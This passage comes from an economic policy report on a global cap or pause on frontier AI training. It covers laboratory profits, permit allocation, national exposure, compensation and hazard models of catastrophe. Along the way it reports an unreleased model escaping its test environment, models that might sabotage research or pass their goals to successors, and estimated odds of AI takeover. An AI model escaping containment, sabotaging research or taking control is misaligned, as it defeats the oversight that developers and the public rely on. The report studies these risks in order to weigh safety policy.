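Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading laboratory earns $40 billion a year and spends $15 billion on running its models and $20 billion on training. A cap that cuts its training costs by 90 percent saves it $18 billion. If it sells as much as before, its profit rises unless competition lowers its prices by more than 45 percent. If half of the training budget goes to contracts it can't cancel or repurpose, it saves only $10 billion, and a price cut of more than 25 percent would leave it worse off. Laboratories already make large price cuts, such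 as OpenAI's fivefold cut in July and Anthropic's 20 percent cut to the price of Claude Opus in September.

Whether the leaders keep their lead depends partly on the level of the cap. A cap at the level of today's best models leaves followers room to catch up, while a much lower one protects the leaders, as long as they may keep selling the models they already have. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, while the largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). A follower held to 10²⁵ would have to match the leaders with about a hundredth of the compute. Assuming better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, catching up would take about four years.

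The leaders' position also depends on whether the cap binds their competitors. A competitor outside the cap could catch up with the leaders and then overtake them.

A laboratory's lead is worth little if its model's weights leak or if a competitor can use the model's answers to train a cheaper one. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month, partly to protect its weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Under a cap, those safeguards would also protect Anthropic's profits.

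### From laboratories to customers

Leading laboratories have promised to buy a lot of compute that they might not need under a cap. Anthropic's contracts could total $807 billion, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). It can leave some early, including a SpaceX deal that it can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But it has committed to at least $417 billion since late 2025, which Yeni Safak equates to nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. At the third-quarter pace, it is about six years. Anthropic could use much of this compute to serve customers, but only if demand for its existing models kept growing.

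Developers that trail the leaders but have enough money and chips would gain the most from a cap set near today's frontier. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that the technology analyst Dan Ives expects Meta and other developers to use any slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic to close the gap. A very low cap would limit these same companies to weaker models.

Open-weight developers would also catch up, but they would keep less of the benefit, because any hosting company can run a published model and sell access to it. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text in August, while Anthropic alone received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers there must therefore have paid at least nearly twice as much for closed models as for open ones to handle the same amount of text. If open models became just as good, customers would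 save much of that difference.

Large cloud companies might earn more cash for a while. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, these companies can stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they have. But Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if its value fell. Smaller cloud companies that borrowed to build for one laboratory have less to fall back on.

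Chipmakers would probably lose the most sales, because their sales depend on how fast computing capacity grows. Suppose a cloud company has 100 chips and buys 70 a year, 50 to expand and 20 to replace old ones. If it stops expanding, it buys only 20 a year, or 71 percent fewer, but it still has 100 chips to rent out.

Firms that build applications on other companies' models would pay less for them if trailing developers caught up with the leaders. They would also worry less that the next general model could do their product's job, but they would have to wait longer for abilities that their future products need. Customers would face the same trade-off, though if the leaders kept their lead, customers would get neither lower prices nor better models.

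### Who gets the value of permits

A limit on the size of each training run doesn't require permits, since any firm can train as many models as it likes below the limit. If a rule limits total training compute instead, someone has to decide who may use it. The right to train then has a scarcity value, equal to the most that firms would pay for it.

Suppose a rule caps training compute at 60 units a year and a permit for each unit sells for $100 million, making the permits worth $6 billion in total. Before the cap, a leader used 60 units, a follower 30 and a newcomer 10. Giving out permits in proportion to past use, known as grandfathering, favors the leader. Auctioning them gives their value to the government.

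| Allocation | Leader | Follower | Newcomer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal permits | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $0 |
| Grandfathering | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0 |
| Auction | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6.0 billion |

If firms can trade freely, all three methods should lead to roughly the same use of compute. A firm that receives a free permit could sell it for $100 million, so it will use the permit only if the training is worth more than that. The choice of method mainly determines who gets the $6 billion. Without trading, equal caps waste some of this value. A newcomer that can use only 10 of its 20 units leaves the other 10 idle, even if the leader would have paid for them.

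Existing schemes for carbon emissions mostly give permits away, because companies that had to buy them might move to countries with laxer rules. Bornstein and Bedi use the same argument for free AI permits. The argument is much weaker for a global limit, since companies would have few places to move to.

In a carbon market, a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but training compute may be more dangerous when one developer uses it all for a single model. Trading could concentrate compute in this way, so a trading scheme would also need a ceiling on the compute used in each training run.

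### The model in the cap-and-trade paper

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for inference, to save energy and help smaller companies. They reject a blanket cap that would also cover training, which they consider harsh, unrealistic and harmful to research.

In their model, a company uses *x* operations a year, and its AI's error is 1/*x*^*k*, so each additional operation helps less than the one before. An operation costs *a*. The company maximizes −1/*x*^*k* − *ax*, which gives

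*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Under the scheme, the company receives allowances for *F* operations and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b*. Each operation now costs *a* + *b*, because using an allowance means not selling it. The best choice falls to

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company cuts its use from 1 to ½. Its payoff changes from −2 to 3*F* − 4, so it gains if its allowances cover more than two-thirds of its original use. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that the scheme reduces computation and can leave a company better off.

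But the number of allowances, *F*, doesn't affect how much the company computes. The company computes less because the model assumes a positive price. In a real market, the price depends on how many allowances exist. If a government issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price would drop to zero and no company would compute less.

The companies cannot all gain. If the companies in the example are all alike, each uses ½, so the market balances only if they receive ½ on average. A company that receives ½ has a payoff of −2.5, which is worse than before. A company that receives more than ⅔ gains, but only because others receive less than ½.

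The proposed allocation also suits inference better than training. Each company's allowances equal its recent computation multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per operation and an adjustment factor, so companies that compute more get more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi chose this method because equal allowances would force leaders such as OpenAI to turn users away. Under a training cap, the same method would reward the companies that train the most.

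The model doesn't show who would profit from a training cap, because it doesn't include competition between companies. A company's payoff depends on its own error rate, regardless of how good its rivals' AI is. The model therefore leaves out the race between companies that a cap would stop, and the chance it would give those behind to catch up.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September and resumed 11 days later (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic delayed its new model and paused its riskier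 reinforcement learning environments, in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for success.

Both companies kept selling existing models, so a pause would barely affect revenue while it lasted. An analyst at SemiAnalysis expects no "material slowdown" in growth from a training pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Most of the loss comes when the delayed model would have gone on sale. Shelving a nearly finished model costs more, because the company has already paid for the training. If a model earns revenue evenly over six months before rivals replace it, releasing it a month late costs about a sixth of that revenue.

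Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after rising 145 percent in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, rather than to the pauses. This suggests that a laboratory's growth soon slows when its models fall behind. Anthropic's prospectus warns that pausing could cause this. A cap that bound all its rivals would largely remove that risk, so what a laboratory loses by pausing alone is a poor estimate of what it would lose under a global limit.

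Share prices give some evidence of which firms would gain or lose from a broader slowdown. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and its rival AMD 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11 percent. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1 to 2 percent in morning trading, which fits Luria's view that big cloud companies could save money by building less.

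None of these figures comes from an event study, which would subtract the change expected from overall market movements and allow for other news, such as that day's rises in oil prices and interest rates. In April, news that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue had a similar effect. SoftBank fell almost 10 percent and an index of chip shares fell 3.2 percent, according to CNA's *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns*.

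The falls in September were small partly because investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. In the private investor's model of a two-year pause, chipmakers lose 56 percent of their value. If that is right, a fall of 3.3 percent means investors raised the probability of such a pause by only about 6 percentage points. But the model also predicts a 34 percent fall for the largest cloud companies, and three of them rose. Investors may have expected a much milder slowdown, or the model may underestimate how much these companies would save.

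### Do laboratories support limits to protect themselves?

Some critics say the leading laboratories want limits to shut out competitors. Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, and that by doing so "they can prevent competition".

A strict, lasting cap would be an expensive way for Anthropic to keep out competitors. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, its revenue is about $67 billion a year. If a cap froze sales there but limited competition so much that 40 percent of revenue became profit, Anthropic would be worth about $540 billion at 20 times yearly profit, a generous price for a company that no longer grows. Its shareholders would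 lose nearly two-thirds of the value of their investment.

The charge is more plausible for milder rules with high fixed costs. If security and outside evaluation cost every developer $200 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.3 percent of its revenue on them, while a developer with revenue of $1 billion would spend 20 percent. The leaders could keep growing while some smaller rivals dropped out. A developer that expects to fall behind also has more to gain from a freeze than one that expects to win.

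Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition doesn't show what Anthropic's motive is, because even a company that wanted only to reduce the risk would want its rivals to slow down too. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers and others would build the dangerous models anyway.

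A laboratory's position on the details of a limit would be better evidence of whether it wants protection from competitors. One that did would favor grandfathered permits and evaluation costs that small developers can't afford. Support for auctioned permits and publicly funded evaluations would be evidence against this motive, because the laboratory would be giving up advantages a limit could bring it.

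## Working out how the costs fall on different countries

In the first years of a global limit on training, countries that export chips would lose the most relative to the size of their economies, while countries that mainly use AI would lose less at first and more later. Each government will judge a limit by what it costs at home, so predicting which countries would join requires dividing the total world cost among them.

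### Four kinds of exposure

A country can lose from a limit in four ways:

- Through production, when customers buy fewer of its chips, data center services or AI models.
- Through use, when new models would have raised output in the rest of its economy.
- Through wealth, when its residents own shares in AI companies, directly or through a pension fund.
- Through strategic position, when a rival gains on it in AI.

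Profits could be counted twice, once under production and once under wealth. The simplest rule is to count lost wages and taxes where the work takes place and lost profits where the shareholders live. If foreigners own half of a Korean chipmaker, half of its lost profit is a loss to other countries. Strategic position has no market price, so it has to be left out of the monetary total.

The table gives rough judgments for a one-year halt on frontier training that does not restrict inference. Each rating is relative to the size of the economy.

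| Country or group | Production | Use | Wealth | Strategic position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medium | High | High | Loses its lead if it stops alone for long |
| China | Medium | Medium | Low | Gains if the United States stops alone |
| Taiwan | Very high | Medium | High | Other countries may depend on it less |
| South Korea | Very high | Medium | High | Little change |
| Netherlands | Medium | Medium | High | Could help enforce a limit |
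| Gulf states | Low so far | Low | Medium | Plans to become an AI hub slow down |
| Rest of the EU | Low | Medium | Medium | Falls no further behind |
| Low-income countries | Very low | Low at first | Very low | Have little say |

### The chip exporters

Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 percent of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report quoted in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). UDN's *IMF估台灣經濟成長雙位數* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026 and puts Taiwan's current account surplus, which is mostly exports minus imports, at 22 percent of GDP.

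South Korea's economy grew only 1.1 percent in 2025. In November the IMF raised its forecast for 2026 to 3.9 percent, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026). Chips made up about half of September's exports, or more than $60 billion.

At that pace Korea exports about $720 billion of chips a year. Suppose half of them go to AI data centers, and a pause cuts AI spending by 27 percent, as in the earlier example where training accounts for 30 percent of that spending. Korea would then sell about $97 billion less. If imported materials and equipment make up 30 percent of the chips' value, GDP would fall by $68 billion, or about 3.4 percent of an economy of roughly $2 trillion. The fall would be larger if cloud companies stopped expanding altogether, and smaller if laptop and phone makers bought the spare memory.

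Much of this loss might be a transfer from Korea to chip buyers. The IMF says higher prices, rather than larger volumes, have driven the rise in AI hardware trade relative to world GDP. If the whole $97 billion came from lower chip prices, Korea would lose all of it, because it would still pay for the imported inputs. But the buyers would save the same amount, so the world as a whole would lose nothing on those sales.

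Few Korean households have shared in the chip boom. The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* (2026) reports that the export gains are concentrated in a few large companies, including Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Real wages rose only 0.2 percent in the first seven months of the year. Many Koreans would therefore notice a chip slump mainly through tax revenue and share prices. The main Korean share index closed 5.5 percent lower on October 13 during a sell-off of AI shares, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

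Part of any slowdown in 2027 would happen even without a limit on frontier AI. The IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and it forecasts that Taiwan's growth will slow to 4.3 percent that year.

The Netherlands is exposed mainly through ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chip factories buy these machines mostly to expand or upgrade, so orders could fall by a larger percentage than chip sales. ASML also gives the Dutch government unusual influence, because a global limit on new chip factories would be hard to enforce without Dutch cooperation. Dutch pension funds hold assets worth more than a year of the country's GDP, much of it in foreign shares, so savers would lose from a fall in American technology stocks.

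### The United States, China and the other users

China and the United States accounted for more than 75 percent of net imports of AI hardware in 2025 and for 57 percent of the data centers built since 2024. Because the United States imports so much of this hardware, its GDP would fall by much less than its AI spending would. Its larger losses would come from reduced use of AI and lower wealth, because it has most of the leading laboratories and its households own much of their value.

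China imports advanced chips but also exports equipment for data centers. Its exports of servers, optical modules and electronic components grew at double-digit rates in the first eight months of 2026, according to *How Asia could benefit from AI-driven expansion of trade* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. These exports are small relative to China's economy, so its government probably cares more about its position in the race with the United States than about the sales it would lose under global limits.

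A reasonable first step in estimating a country's losses through use is to scale the American estimate by how much the country uses AI. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a one-year delay costs the United States 3.3 percent of GDP in 2030. A country that used AI for half as many tasks would lose about 1.6 percent. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) projects that AI will raise growth in the near term mainly through investment, especially in advanced economies, and only later through productivity. Countries that neither build nor supply data centers would therefore lose little in the first year or two.

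Most of the European Union is largely in this position. However, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for the euro zone from 0.9 to 1.1 percent, partly because of AI investment, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). A halt could also free grid capacity. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and could use 31 percent by 2034, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. If a limit slowed data center construction, Ireland would lose some investment but could connect other customers, such as housing and factories, sooner.

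The Gulf states are relying on cheap energy and state money to attract data centers, and their funds have bought stakes in AI companies. War has hurt these economies far more than a one-year pause would. The IMF expects GDP in 2026 to shrink by 3.3 percent in Saudi Arabia, 3.9 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 15.6 percent in Qatar. Contractions this large make it very uncertain how these economies would perform without a limit. A government that needs new sources of income may also resist a limit more strongly than its current AI revenue would suggest.

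### Would poor countries lose more from a delay?

The argument that they would starts with the fact that money is worth more to people who have little. With logarithmic utility, an extra $100 does 50 times as much good for someone who consumes a fiftieth as much. Jones (2023) uses this idea in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for growth, and notes that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries.

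In his model, *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If AI raises consumption by a rate *g* each year and causes extinction with a yearly probability *δ*, continuing is worthwhile as long as

*δ* ≤ *g*/*v*.

For an average American, *v* is about 6, so with growth of 10 percent the highest acceptable risk is 1.7 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, *v* falls to 6 − ln 50, or about 2.1, for someone who consumes a fiftieth as much. That person would accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent a year for the same growth. A limit that suits Americans could therefore be too strict for people in poor countries.

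This doesn't work for every version of the model. If γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to the American average. Someone consuming half the American average would accept a risk of 4 percent a year. But for anyone consuming less than a seventh of the average, *v* is negative, which would mean their life is worse than death. That is absurd, so we can't use the formula to work out what risk the poorest people would accept.

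Even with logarithmic utility, the argument assumes that AI raises consumption as quickly in poor countries as in rich ones. If AI raised consumption by 3 percent a year in a poor country and 10 percent in the United States, the acceptable risk in the poor country would be 1.4 percent, lower than in the United States. The ranking reverses when the poor country's gain is less than about 35 percent of the American gain.

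Poor countries will probably see a smaller gain, at least at first, partly because they usually adopt technology late. Suppose a country starts using new models five years after their release, and developers make up for a one-year pause within three years. Developers would then have caught up before the pause affected the country. If they never caught up, the country would lose a year of progress, but five years later than the leading countries.

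Better AI could also take work away from poor countries. Suppose a country earns 8 percent of its GDP from call centers and office work for foreign companies, and new models would eliminate a tenth of that work every year. A one-year delay would then preserve 0.8 percent of GDP each year until the work was gone, minus what the workers could have earned elsewhere. The benefit would be smaller if existing models could already do most of the work.

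Poor countries also have little say over the danger. A handful of companies and governments decide how fast to build frontier AI, but everyone would die if it caused human extinction. Jones's calculation shows how much risk people with certain preferences would accept, but it doesn't show that anyone has asked them.

The argument that limits would hurt poor countries is weak against a short delay and much stronger against a permanent ban. Countries that adopt AI late lose less from a short delay, but over decades they would miss its benefits too. AI that could do the work of doctors and engineers might also do more good where they are scarcest. Low-income countries are also poorly placed to absorb any loss. The IMF says many of them import energy and have little connection to the technology supply chain, so they face higher import bills without the income from AI exports.

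### Why a limit can favor the leader or the follower

When a limit binds only the leading country, how quickly others catch up depends on whether they advance through their own research or by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both routes. Gan calls the second "diffusion", meaning the spread of methods from leader to follower, not the adoption of AI by firms.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when it is 100 points ahead, the follower gains 10.6 points from diffusion in the first month, but only 5.3 a month once the gap has halved. The follower must rely increasingly on its own research, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six.

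The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are scenario inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. Gan worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In a simpler version of the model, the same catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The model therefore can't show that the United States could safely stop for a year. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion.

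A leader can slow down and still keep its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main scenario, this takes about 0.9 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because Gan assumes a weak follower, whose own research would run at 13 percent of the leader's pace if both had the same capability at the same date.

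If both countries stop, the leader keeps its lead, but it has less time to detect cheating and respond as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed later could catch up faster. In the scenario, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

The terms of a limit can shift this balance. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, for example by restricting chips, lengthens the initial catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, for example with better protection against theft, lengthens it by 2.9 months. A follower would therefore have reason to resist an agreement with strict secrecy rules, even if the leader faced the same limit on training.

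### Compensating the countries that lose

When a limit is worth more to one country than it costs another, a payment can leave both better off. Gan's model shows how this could help an agreement last. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would gain most by secretly advancing while the other paused. Monitoring deters this, but each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from the agreement. With Gan's invented payoffs, the agreement holds until about month 19 if both countries have equal prospects in a race. If the leader's prospects are slightly better, at 55 to 45, the follower gains less from pausing and the agreement holds only until about month 11.

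Suppose the leader promised to pay the follower about 4 percent of the leader's own payoff from cooperating, due at the end and only if the follower had complied. The agreement would then last until about month 16, by a calculation from Gan's formulas. The exact months are unreliable because no evidence supports the payoffs, but a small transfer to the less willing country could matter a lot.

Compensating poor countries would be cheap. Low-income countries together produce roughly $600 billion a year, so if a delay reduced their output by 1 percent, covering the loss would cost about $6 billion a year. Covering Korea's loss in the earlier example would cost more than ten times as much. Rich chip exporters might instead insure themselves. Korea plans to start a Future Fund with its windfall revenue from chips, according to The Korea Times' *AI boom sustains Korea's growth despite global headwinds*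 (2026). The fund is meant to support long-term growth, but similar savings could cushion a fall in exports.

Shared access to existing models could replace some of the money. If full use of existing AI would add 10 percent to a country's output, raising its use from 5 to 15 percent of that level would add 1 percent, enough to cover the loss above. But a free subscription is of little use without reliable electricity and internet, and anyone can already download open models, so paying for power and connections might help more than paying for licenses. Giving a rival country access is riskier because it could help that country's developers catch up.

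The best precedent for direct payments is the fund set up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991 richer members have paid into it to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund has spent more than $4 billion on converting factories that made products such as refrigerators and foam, closing chemical plants, training technicians and staffing national ozone offices. China and India joined the treaty only after its members agreed to create the fund. By 2010 developing countries had ended nearly all production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals.

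The money did not achieve this alone. The treaty also gave developing countries more time and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Most importantly, companies had found substitutes for CFCs, so the fund could pay the difference in cost between a refrigerator factory that used CFCs and one that didn't. A frontier model that nobody may train has no comparable substitute. The main loss would be forgone growth, and governments could argue indefinitely about its size.

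A fund for an AI limit would work better if it paid for things inspectors can check, such as converting a training cluster to inference, hosting monitors or connecting clinics to existing models. It should base payments on the facilities that existed before negotiations began. Otherwise a country could start building a training cluster just to be paid for closing it.

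## Estimating how much catastrophic risk a delay removes

A delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Otherwise developers face the same dangers later, and the delay can add to the risk, because models already in use carry some danger every month.

### Adding up the danger

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazards of all the months add up to the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

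P = 1 − exp(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from the models already in use and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, because nobody can be sure how the new model will behave, and it does not depend on how long the advance takes.

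Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models in use carry a hazard of 0.2 percent a month (state hazard) and that each new generation adds a one-time hazard of 3 percent (step hazard). Five generations at six-month intervals take 30 months. Over that time, state hazard adds up to 0.06 and step hazard to 0.15, and the total of 0.21 corresponds to a 19 percent probability of catastrophe. If a limit stretches the intervals to 12 months, total state hazard doubles to 0.12 while step hazard stays the same, and the probability rises to 24 percent. But if safety researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards, the probability falls to 13 percent.

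A pause similarly stops step hazard while it lasts, but the same steps follow afterwards unless the pause is permanent. Its benefit therefore depends on how much researchers learn during the pause about controlling, understanding and testing AI models.

### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options for regulators. The group wrote them for the United States but also considers them promising for an international limit.

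1. Pause: companies have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
2. Minimum shares: companies have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. They publish the safety research, so they gain little by passing off other work as safety.
3. Older models for AI research: companies may use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months ago. This delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.
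4. Risk limits: outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it at, for example, 1 percent existential risk per month.

The group would start with the pause, which needs little preparation, and would use only one of the second and third options. It thinks risk limits are the best option if done well. A company can meet them by slowing down, but also by choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model. However, assessors would have to make accurate judgments under pressure from the companies, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes.

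The AI Futures Project's worked example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this "takeoff" takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

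Limiting each company to a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month can still allow a high total risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.9, which means a 59 percent probability of catastrophe. To keep the probability at 40 percent over that time, each would have to average about 0.6 percent a month.

### Learning first and developing later

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds these judgments into an economic model. A laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later AI model by exp(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

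To estimate how fast the stock grows, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, with safety research continuing as usual. This requires each month of safety research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year of research multiplies that hazard by 0.36. Gan calls this rate the fitted productivity. It is the AI Futures Project's judgment in another form, so it isn't independent evidence. It may also be too high, since under risk limits some of the improvement would come from safer designs and closer monitoring rather than from an extra year of research.

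The model tests whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard at or below 4.9 percent a month (about 1.6 percent for each of three companies) and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from overtaking.

Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would need to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the fitted case, no rule could keep the hazard under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

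Gan proposes that the laboratory pause model development for 12 months and put all its compute into safety research. After that, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original 18-month development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety.

Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the fitted case. At the fitted productivity, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At 0.69 times that productivity, the plan leaves a risk of 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would get from AI services over five years. Full-speed development would then carry a risk above 75 percent if the models were equally dangerous.

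A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose a cheaper plan, with 7.5 months of learning followed by development that leaves 39 percent of compute for customers. This plan costs 4.1 percent of five-year service value and leaves a risk of 8 percent.

Both percentages are small because services near the end of the five years are worth far more than those at the start. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value under the cheaper plan and all of it under the stricter one, because the stricter plan has the laboratory serve nobody for 30 months. That is much harsher than a typical training pause, which leaves existing services running. If the takeoff at full speed lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value under the stricter plan.

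Much of the reduction in risk comes from moving compute into safety research rather than from the delay itself. The table shows the risk that remains after a 12-month delay, starting from 75 percent and using the fitted productivity. In every row, the laboratory develops its models at the original speed after the delay. The first result is a calculation from Gan's formulas.

| Compute for safety research during the delay | Compute for safety research afterwards | Remaining risk |
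|---|---|---|
| None, all serves customers | 5% | 57% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 55% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | All that neither development nor customers use | 2% |

In the last row, customers receive nothing until development is complete. In the first row, risk still falls because the model assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what researchers learn from AI models already in use. Many proposals for a pause don't specify what companies should do with the freed chips, and companies would probably use them to serve paying customers. The result is then likely to be closer to the first row than to the others.

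### What a year buys

Few experts put the risk as high as 75 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and an estimate of 25 percent from the group Samotsvety Forecasting.

These figures measure different things. The 75 percent applies to a rapid takeoff at full speed. Samotsvety estimated the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) takes over by 2100. That estimate includes futures in which such AI arrives late or governments regulate it strictly, and it dates from September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Survey respondents may likewise have assumed that governments would act, in which case their answers are too low to serve as a baseline for the risk without a limit.

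Whatever the starting probability P, multiplying the cumulative hazard by 0.36 leaves a risk of

1 − (1 − P)^0.36.

If safety research is half as productive, a year of delay multiplies the hazard by 0.6, the square root of 0.36. The table shows the results, which exclude any danger from the year of delay itself.

| Starting risk | Risk after a year at the fitted productivity | Reduction in percentage points | Reduction at half the productivity |
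|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 39% | 36 | 19 |
| 25% | 9.8% | 15 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The 36-point reduction from a starting risk of 75 percent follows almost directly from the judgment Gan used to obtain 0.36. In Gan's model, waiting adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the remaining risk from 39 to 40 percent. But for someone who starts at 1 percent, the whole benefit would be canceled if a year of waiting added 0.6 points of risk from any cause.

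The last column assumes the same starting risk whether safety research is strong or weak. But if safety research is half as productive and the models are just as dangerous, full-speed development also becomes riskier. In Gan's scenario, its risk rises from 75 to 94 percent, and a year of delay then lowers that risk by about 13 percentage points.

When experts disagree this much, using the median estimate can understate the expected benefit of a delay. If an appraiser puts 30 percent weight on a starting risk of 1 percent, 60 percent weight on 5 percent, and 10 percent weight on 75 percent, a year of delay at the fitted productivity lowers the risk by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.2 points at the median estimate of 5 percent. More than half of that average reduction comes from the 10 percent weight on the highest risk.

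All these calculations depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Researchers can test how often a technique stops a model from deceiving its users, but they can't observe how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would also need to know whether techniques developed on today's models still work on much stronger ones. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Even if he is right, an appraiser still can't tell from this whether a year's delay would remove 60 percent of the hazard or 6 percent.

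### When slowing down buys little or adds risk

In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, requiring companies to use older models for AI research raises the risk by 17 points and minimum compute shares raise it by 5 points, because both make developers spend more months with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because developers return with more compute and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins in month 15 of the 18-month takeoff raises the risk by 8 points because the models in use are already dangerous.

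Gan also compared the rules under each of ten assumptions about how safety research works. Each time, Gan started from a risk of 75 percent and adjusted each rule to cause at most a year's delay. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowers the risk. A minus sign means the risk rises.

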